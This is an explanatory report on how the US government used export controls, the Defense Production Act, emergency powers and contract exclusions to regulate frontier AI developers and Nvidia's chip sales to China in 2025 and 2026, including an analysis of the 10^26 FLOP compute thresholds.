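# US Federal Regulation of Frontier AI and the Growing Use of National-Security Powers, 2025–2026

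## The federal powers that can reach an AI company

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of American companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. The United States has no general statute on frontier models. Developers don't need a federal licence to train one, and no federal law requires them to test one before releasing it to the public.

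Federal agencies have intervened in AI companies' work, and did so often in 2026. They ordered Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two of its models, shut it out of defence contracts, and asked developers to hold back releases and research. Each time, officials either used a power that Congress had written for another purpose or made a request with no formal power behind it. A law firm's overview on Mondaq (2026) describes this as oversight through "existing legal authorities and informal coordination".

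### Why officials treat frontier models as a security matter

Cyber-attack is the most immediate worry. A model that can write and repair software can also look for flaws that attackers could exploit. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and at first let only the government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies test it. According to Mondaq, the model reportedly found exploitable flaws that human researchers had missed for decades in widely used systems. Biological weapons are the other standard concern. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with a basic technical education make such a weapon.

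The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, largely out of fear that the chips would speed up China's military development. Unlike chips, an AI model can be stolen by copying a file. The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

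### Federal policy in 2025

For most of 2025, the declared policy was to regulate AI companies less. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an order that told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden-era export rule on AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026).

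In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which made more than 90 recommendations. Most were meant to speed up building, through quicker permits for data centres and fewer federal rules. But the plan also recommended that the Commerce Department evaluate frontier models for national-security risks and enforce its chip controls more strictly, so the administration had left itself room to act on chips and security testing from the start. Lawyers writing in mid-2026 saw a reversal, which is a fair description of its policy on models. Just Security called that June's export order against Anthropic "a remarkable contrast" with the earlier hands-off approach, and the firm on Mondaq wrote that the government had "pivoted hard".

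The White House and much of the industry also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. State lawmakers and attorneys general from both parties opposed the provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In November Trump asked Congress to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for a single national standard. CNA reported that attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia replied that Congress had set no such standard, and that blocking state laws in the meantime risked "disastrous consequences". Congress passed the defence bill without the provision. In December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Attorney General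 to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws remained, and some go further than any federal requirement. California now requires major developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Congress has passed narrow AI laws, such as the 2025 Take It Down Act on intimate images published without consent, but no general one. An administration that wanted to act on a frontier model in 2026 therefore had to rely on older laws.

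### Export controls

US export controls cover weapons, nuclear materials and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications (Fergusson and Kerr, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021). The dual-use controls are the ones that matter for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

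Whether any of this applies to an AI model depends on definitions. An *item* is a commodity, a piece of software or a technology, and the U.S. Code defines *technology* as including information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". An *export* is any transfer of an item out of the country. The U.S. Code also counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a *deemed export* because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. The method doesn't matter, and Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide to these rules, lists emails, conversations, video sessions and downloads from the cloud. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a licence requirement on a company's technology can apply to sharing it with a colleague in the same office who has a foreign passport and no green card.

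The definitions also leave gaps. Published technology and software mostly fall outside the EAR, so BIS has little power over a model whose weights anyone can download. It is also far from clear that a person abroad who uses a chatbot receives an export, because the weights stay on the company's server and only text is sent back. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export.

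BIS can impose a licence requirement in several ways. It can publish a rule, and to act quickly it can publish an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public comments on it. It can also put a foreign company or institution on the *Entity List*, after which suppliers need a licence to send that party the goods the listing covers. A committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury makes these listings by majority vote. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the party is, or may become, involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy.

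The quickest instrument is the *is-informed letter*, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a named company that a specific export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without a published rule. According to Just Security, the legal basis is a finding that the activity may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The relevant rules are in BIS's *Part 744 Control Policy End User and End Use Based*, which restricts exports according to who will use them and for what. BIS's controls on other uses, such as supercomputers, also provide for these letters. Before 2026, Commerce sent them fairly regularly, mainly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment with customers in China, and a public rule often followed.

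A licence requirement can work like a ban in practice, because BIS can refuse the licence or delay its decision, and the company must not export in the meantime. ECRA exempts these decisions from the ordinary court review of agency action. A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a Korean War statute, lets the president make a company supply the government, whereas export controls stop a company from supplying certain buyers. The act covers more than weapons. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes it as a general power of national mobilisation whose application to AI "can be substantial".

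Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president broad discretion to compel companies, allowing him to use its powers where he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The routine use is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's contract before its other orders. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that an AI company would have to sell the government the same access it sells everyone else, but serve the government first. The president may also require a company to accept a contract it does not want, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the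 government could not otherwise meet its needs without significantly dislocating that market, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The extent of these broader powers is disputed. Rozenshtein reports that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can make a company accept contracts for products it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Baker's reading seems to fit the text better. If so, the government can fairly easily use the DPA to demand an existing model, but would have difficulty using it to demand a model retrained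 to its wishes. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so there is little practice to go by.

Title VII of the Act contains a milder power, to demand information. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as needed to administer the Act. This includes studying what American industry can do for national defence. An official must first define the inquiry's scope and purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. A company can ask for confidential treatment, which the president may override in the interest of national defence. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter its executives.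 The Biden administration based its 2023 reporting requirement on this power.

Unlike ECRA, most of the DPA has an expiry date, and Congress has lately renewed it a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in autumn 2025, and agencies could not award new priority-rated contracts while it was out of force, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and then until 30 September, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records. On 2 September, Trump signed a stopgap spending law, which the White House announced in *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of the text that the U.S. Congress printed in its record changes the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Unless Congress acts, the DPA's main powers will end on that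 date, though the power to demand information will run for two more years.

A longer renewal, the pending DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August.

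### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the law behind most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block, regulate or forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. For years after the older export law expired, presidents kept the export rules (EAR) in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA, until Congress passed ECRA in 2018.

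IEEPA is poorly suited to controlling AI models because Congress exempted "information or informational materials" in any format or medium, with examples ranging from films and photographs to CD-ROMs and news feeds. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning the video app TikTok. A chatbot's answers also resemble information. Weights are a harder case, because nobody reads them and the exemption excludes some export-controlled material. ECRA cross-references the exemption, so a company could raise the same argument against an export order. The Supreme Court has also shown that it will enforce limits on emergency power. Early in 2026 it struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA.

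One power derived from IEEPA covers foreign technology that Americans buy. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign information technology and let the Secretary of Commerce forbid, or attach conditions to, deals involving technology from "foreign adversaries", a list that includes China and Russia. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky from selling in the United States, and then wrote rules against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Those rules also provide for is-informed letters. Under the eCFR's *“Is-informed” notices*, BIS may tell an individual carmaker or importer that a transaction needs specific authorisation, and CustomsMobile's copy of the rule lists IEEPA as the legal authority. Commerce could use the same power against a Chinese AI model sold in the United States, but the power applies much less readily to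 an American company selling an American model.

### Exclusion from government contracts

The government can refuse to buy from a company even when it cannot give that company orders. Two statutes let officials exclude a supplier on the ground that it endangers government systems, a step known as a supply-chain risk designation. Congress was concerned about sabotage, in which an adversary tampers with a product to spy on or disable the system that uses it.

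The statutes differ mostly in procedure, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which works through a council of several agencies, the company gets 30 days' notice and a chance to respond, and can then challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. Section 3252 of title 10, the military part of the U.S. Code, leaves the decision to the Pentagon, which doesn't have to notify the company or hear its response. If officials limit disclosure of their decision, no court may review it under that section. The section covers only contracts for national-security systems, and the Secretary of Defense must first determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Before 2026, no court had interpreted either statute, and no American company was known to have been designated under either.

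### Voluntary testing

The Commerce Department also houses the government's main testers of AI models, who have no power to compel anyone. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards but does not enforce them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, SC Media reported. The institute would evaluate the models' capabilities and risks and suggest improvements. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward national-security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

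Under agreements like these, a company can decline a test or release a model over the testers' objections. But CAISI and BIS both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, so the risk of doing so depends on what else the Commerce Department might do. In June 2026, Trump ordered a broader but still voluntary scheme of review before release. Within days, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the lawyers on Mondaq asked how voluntary the scheme could be.

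### The ordinary alternative: consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also investigate an AI company, under a law unrelated to national security. Since 1938, the Federal Trade Commission Act has forbidden "unfair or deceptive" practices in nearly every industry. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them, such as a product's safety. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

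The FTC can demand documents and take testimony under oath to find out whether a company has broken this law. It could ask an AI developer for the tests behind a claim that a model is safe or for records of problems after its release, and it could question the executives who approved the release.

The FTC may end up asking about some of the same safeguards that worry security officials, but it must use different procedures. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw a subpoena, and if the agency refuses, it needs a judge to enforce it. To change how a company behaves, the agency must negotiate a settlement or prove its case, either before an administrative judge, with an appeal to the federal courts, or in court directly. That can take years, whereas an export-control letter needs no hearing and binds the company on the day it arrives. The FTC also has to show harm or deception that affects consumers,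 and a model that might help a foreign intelligence service break into a power grid does not fit that test easily.

| Power | Who holds it | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls (ECRA and the EAR) | Commerce Department, through BIS | Keeping dual-use goods and know-how from foreign militaries and weapons programmes |
| Defense Production Act | The president, who can delegate to agencies | Mobilising industry for the Korean War |
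| IEEPA | The president, after declaring an emergency | Sanctions and other responses to foreign threats |
| Controls on foreign information technology | Secretary of Commerce, under IEEPA | Keeping adversaries' equipment and software out of American networks |
| Supply-chain exclusion | The Pentagon, or an interagency council and the officials it advises | Protecting government systems from sabotage and spying |
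| Voluntary testing agreements | CAISI, with each company's consent | Research into the safety of AI models |
| Consumer protection | FTC | Stopping unfair and deceptive business practices |

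## Rules based on computing power: the 2023 reporting order and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

Before federal officials began issuing orders to individual AI companies, the Biden administration wrote two general rules that identified frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Both set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 reporting order on its first day and never enforced the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule.

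### The reporting order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them from theft. They also had to report the results of safety tests in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order gave the government no power to stop a training run or a release.

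Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, and critics in Congress and the technology industry objected that the Act was not meant for this. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that the order was partly a response to worries about discrimination and lost jobs, but its reporting duties rested on a Cold War defence law. These duties are quite different from the Act's ordinary uses. Agencies can use it to guarantee loans, commit to purchases and pay for new production capacity when defence supply chains fall short, according to *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington. An AI developer training a commercial chatbot, by contrast, has no government contract to fill and is not causing a shortage.

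The administration relied on the Act's separate power to demand information. Commerce had used that power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding, but those surveys mostly covered an industry at a single point in time. The order asked a few companies for continuing reports on unreleased products. The power is probably broad enough to cover such reports, but it would have been a much weaker basis for making companies run tests or delay a release. No developer sued, so no court ruled on the question.

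In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would require companies to report each quarter whether they were training a model above 10^26 FLOP or building a cluster above a set size, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions about the model, its security and its test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS took comments but never issued a final rule. The proposal lost its purpose when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration remained willing to use the Act, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act's stronger powers against Anthropic.

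### How much computing 10^26 FLOP takes

Nvidia's H100 was the standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order. On paper it performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In a real training run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4×10^14 useful operations per second is a reasonable figure. A company with 10,000 of them would need most of a year to reach the threshold:

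10,000 chips × 4×10^14 FLOP per second = 4×10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 FLOP ÷ 4×10^18 FLOP per second = 2.5×10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The same run takes about 29 days with 100,000 chips. The order's threshold for reporting a cluster is a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, which equals roughly 100,000 H100s.

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The order therefore applied to the next generation of models, not those already on the market. In September 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s running, which could reach the threshold in about a month. A run of that size would previously have taken a large developer most of a year.

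### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it as an interim final rule under its export-control statute, ECRA. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but 15 May was the deadline for both compliance and public comments. Earlier controls had concentrated on keeping advanced chips from China and other adversaries. The new rule required a licence to send them anywhere in the world, then relaxed that requirement according to the destination and the buyer's home country.

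Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) sets out three groups of countries, which lawyers call tiers:

| Tier | Advanced chips | Weights of covered models |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No national quota; companies from these countries could mostly buy without a licence | No licence for companies from these countries that stored the weights securely |
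| 2: most of the world, including India, Israel and Poland | Licences normally granted until the country's quota ran out, then refused | Licences normally refused to local companies |
| 3: China, Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave each tier 2 country a quota of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on, which is nearly 16,000 for an H100. A country whose government gave Washington security assurances could get up to double the quota. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, needed no licence and did not count against the quota.

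The rule set a separate authorisation process for large data centres. A company from a tier 1 country could apply for a "universal" authorisation, which let it build almost anywhere outside tier 3. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside tier 1 countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside tier 1. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. Companies from tier 2 could apply for a separate "national" authorisation for each country, with a ceiling that rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to more than 300,000 in 2027.

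The quotas alone could not keep frontier training in allied countries, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s reaches 10^26 FLOP in about two months. BIS therefore explicitly required the authorised data centres to get its permission before training a model above the threshold outside tier 1, or renting out computing power for a company from outside tier 1 to train one.

The rule also contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, whose weights are not published. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 10^26 operations as the initial threshold for training compute. The control could apply to a model that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the company had used chips subject to US export rules. It also applied to sharing weights with foreign staff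 inside the United States, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in tier 1 countries, so American developers did not have to apply for a licence for each foreign researcher.

The rule exempted open model weights. BIS also did not control a closed model if its training had taken fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model, so the threshold would rise as more capable open models were published. Developers could still serve foreign customers. A user in Brazil, for example, could keep querying a model on an American company's servers.

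BIS set unusually detailed security requirements for weights held abroad. A data centre had to keep them on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast information could leave through every connection to the weights, so that a thief could not copy them out unnoticed. Staff who entered without an escort had to pass background checks, and server rooms could have no windows. Because export law applies when something leaves the country, a developer that kept its weights in the United States and applied for none of the rule's authorisations had no such duties, although a spy could steal the weights there too.

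### The argument over the rule

Biden officials cited the familiar fears of biological weapons and cyber-attacks, and added chemical weapons and mass surveillance. The rule's preamble cites assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. For commercial reasons, officials also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", a phrase from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They expected countries to accept American security conditions in return for American chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the rule would keep the technology from adversaries "while we continue to broadly share the benefits with partner countries".

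Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, attacked the rule at once. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported that Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it an "anti-China" measure in disguise that "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He also complained that it would control technology already found in gaming PCs. That was an exaggeration, because the rule let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside tier 3, according to Covington.

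Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, objected mainly that BIS had rushed out a complex rule without properly consulting the industry, and he asked the incoming administration to withdraw it. The complaint was partly fair, since an agency takes comments on an interim final rule only after issuing it. But BIS did leave four months for comments before anyone had to comply.

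The choice of allies was harder to defend. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* lists Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union among the allies that BIS left out of tier 1. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the concern that such countries would turn away from American technology. Because the rule exempted open-weight models, they could use these as an "escape hatch". If they had, the quotas would have reduced the influence that the spread of American technology was supposed to bring. BIS never applied the rule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

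### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised to repeal and replace it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

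Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the legal position. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its discretion while it prepared a new rule. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce's blanket promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had suspended every duty in it, so the promise was itself a rule that Commerce was legally required to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force.

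The decision changed little in practice. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, noted that the GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But the decision left exporters with a legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory pursue shipments that this one allowed. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule.

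BIS had still not published a replacement by June 2026. It had sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February under the new title "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In June, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models through an order that applied only to that company. It did not use its general control on model weights, which was still in the regulations.

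BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule, effective 19 November 2026, in a regulation that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of rented computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, the data-centre authorisations and classification 4E091, which was the only export classification BIS had written for model weights.

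### What a compute threshold catches and misses

Regulators like a compute threshold because a developer can apply it in advance. A company planning a training run knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, but nobody knows what the model can do until it exists. The threshold also spares small developers. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, which costs around $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Universities and most start-ups cannot afford that, so they would have had nothing to report.

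A fixed reporting threshold becomes easier to stay under as training gets more efficient. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a model took 10^26 FLOP to train when Biden signed the order, an equally capable model would take about an eighth as much two years later, and its developer would not have to report it.

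Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell far below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the exemption for open weights would have covered them anyway. The first, V3, was released in December 2024. It used about 37 billion of its parameters for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek built a reasoning model on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several mathematics and programming tests.

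Much of what makes a model useful or dangerous is now added after the main training run. Developers train models further on particular skills, and reasoning models do better when they use more computing power on each answer, but a count of training operations leaves out the computing power used to answer. The Diffusion Rule limited further training, but the limit was generous. An authorised data centre outside tier 1 could fine-tune a covered model with up to 25% of the operations in its original training. For a model at the threshold, that is 2.5×10^25 FLOP, more than the estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

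A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as chips improve, including models that no longer stand out. Biden's order let Commerce revise the figure to account for this. The Diffusion Rule had a cleverer solution, which was to raise the threshold as openly available models improved, because there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download one as good. But BIS said the models would be compared on "widely used benchmarks" without naming any. The rule also gave foreign developers indirect influence over American controls. If a Chinese company published a strong enough model, American developers could export closed models of similar strength without a licence under 4E091.

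These faults mattered less for the reporting order than for the Diffusion Rule. If the order covered a harmless model, the developer lost some time on paperwork, and if it missed dangerous models, Commerce could lower the threshold once it noticed. Under the Diffusion Rule, the same errors could block a developer's foreign sale or let a dangerous model's weights leave the country, and BIS cannot recall weights once someone abroad has copied them.

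## Nvidia's chips: licence letters, revenue shares and the rule on rented computing

While the AI Diffusion Rule went unenforced, BIS kept using the same statute, ECRA, to decide which AI chips Chinese companies could have. Most of these decisions concerned Nvidia, which in mid-2025 had more than 90% of the market for chips used to build AI systems, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. Between April 2025 and November 2026 the government stopped Nvidia's sales to China, allowed them again and asked for a share of the revenue. It then restricted how data centres in other countries could use chips they already owned.

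### The H20 letter

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier controls. BIS sorts AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the measure behind the Diffusion Rule's quotas. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits). The H20's is a little under 2,400, just low enough for Nvidia to sell it in China without a licence. The low TPP made the H20 a poor chip for training models. It was still good for running them, because generating answers depends heavily on memory speed and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

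On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. The requirement came in an is-informed letter, so it applied at once. Nvidia told shareholders that officials worried the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, faced the same restriction on its MI308 chip.

Nvidia had H20s in stock and more on order, and few customers outside China wanted them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light* reported that the company expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion. The charge it took for that quarter was lower, at $4.5 billion, because it could reuse some of the materials. The restriction also halved Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*.

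Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spent the next three months lobbying. In July he met President Trump in the Oval Office and argued that the United States was giving up a huge market to Chinese chipmakers. Within days, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The licence requirement stayed in place, but officials now planned to approve applications.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the decision by saying that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest chip, though it had not been the fastest in April either. He also linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets, and officials hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. None of these reasons addressed the concern about supercomputers.

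### The 15% share

BIS began issuing the licences in August 2025, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had negotiated the figure down. Export licences often carry conditions, but these normally limit what happens to the product, for example by banning resale. Taking a share of the seller's revenue does not help keep the chips out of military laboratories.

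On 12 August the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the mechanics and legality of the payments. At the end of the month Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had published no regulation requiring it, and that paying might expose the company to lawsuits.

Nvidia had little H20 revenue to share. Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to late October. The government's 15% share would have been at most $7.5 million. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion.

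### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25%. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

This time the government did write rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January without a prior comment period. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse a licence for such chips. It now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that the exporter certifies several things:

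- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders because of the sale.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

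The regulation does not mention the 25%, but it made the money easy to collect because its more lenient policy covers only chips exported *from the United States*. If Nvidia sent an H200 straight from Taiwan, where its manufacturer makes the chips, BIS would still presume that it should refuse the licence. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and US customs officers can charge a duty when the chips enter the country.

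The day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, including the H200. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses. Customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports, but Trump's proclamation ruled out that refund. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries.

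In late February 2026, Nvidia said the government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them.

### The legal objections

ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export licence application. The 15% arrangement looks like such a fee. The government could reply that the companies agreed to share their revenue as part of a wider bargain, not to have their applications processed. But the companies got their licences after agreeing to pay, and if that argument were accepted, an agency could avoid the ban by calling any fee a bargain.

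The Constitution also forbids Congress to tax "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court applies this ban strictly, and in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government set the charge as a percentage of the cargo's value. A fee must roughly match the service it pays for, and the cost of reviewing a licence does not rise with Nvidia's sales.

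The administration might answer that the payments were voluntary, which is not very convincing when the alternative was to sell nothing. A better argument is that the ban on export taxes may not cover chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China, because they never leave an American state. The ban on licence fees does not depend on where the chips ship from, so it is the stronger objection to the 15% share.

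The administration says the money it collects on the H200 is an import tariff, which the Constitution allows and ECRA's ban on fees does not cover. The Supreme Court has also read section 232 broadly. In *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), it let the president use the section to charge licence fees on imported oil. The Court's 2026 decision against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different statute.

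Critics can still object that the tariff is in substance an export tax, because it exempts most of the chips that stay in the United States and charges those that leave. An H200 that spends a few days in a test laboratory on its way to China also seems unlikely to threaten American security. But the 25% tariff has a published text and a statutory basis, which the 15% revenue share lacked, so a court would probably find the tariff much easier to uphold.

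It is unclear whether a court will rule on the 15% share. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest right to sue, but they wanted the licences, and BIS could have refused their next applications.

Both arrangements also give the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts on security grounds. The payments to the Treasury do not reduce any security risk from selling the chips to Chinese companies.

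### Megaspeed

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's chips without owning them. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, who uses them over the internet. This was mostly lawful before November 2026, whereas sending the chips on to China without a licence is smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

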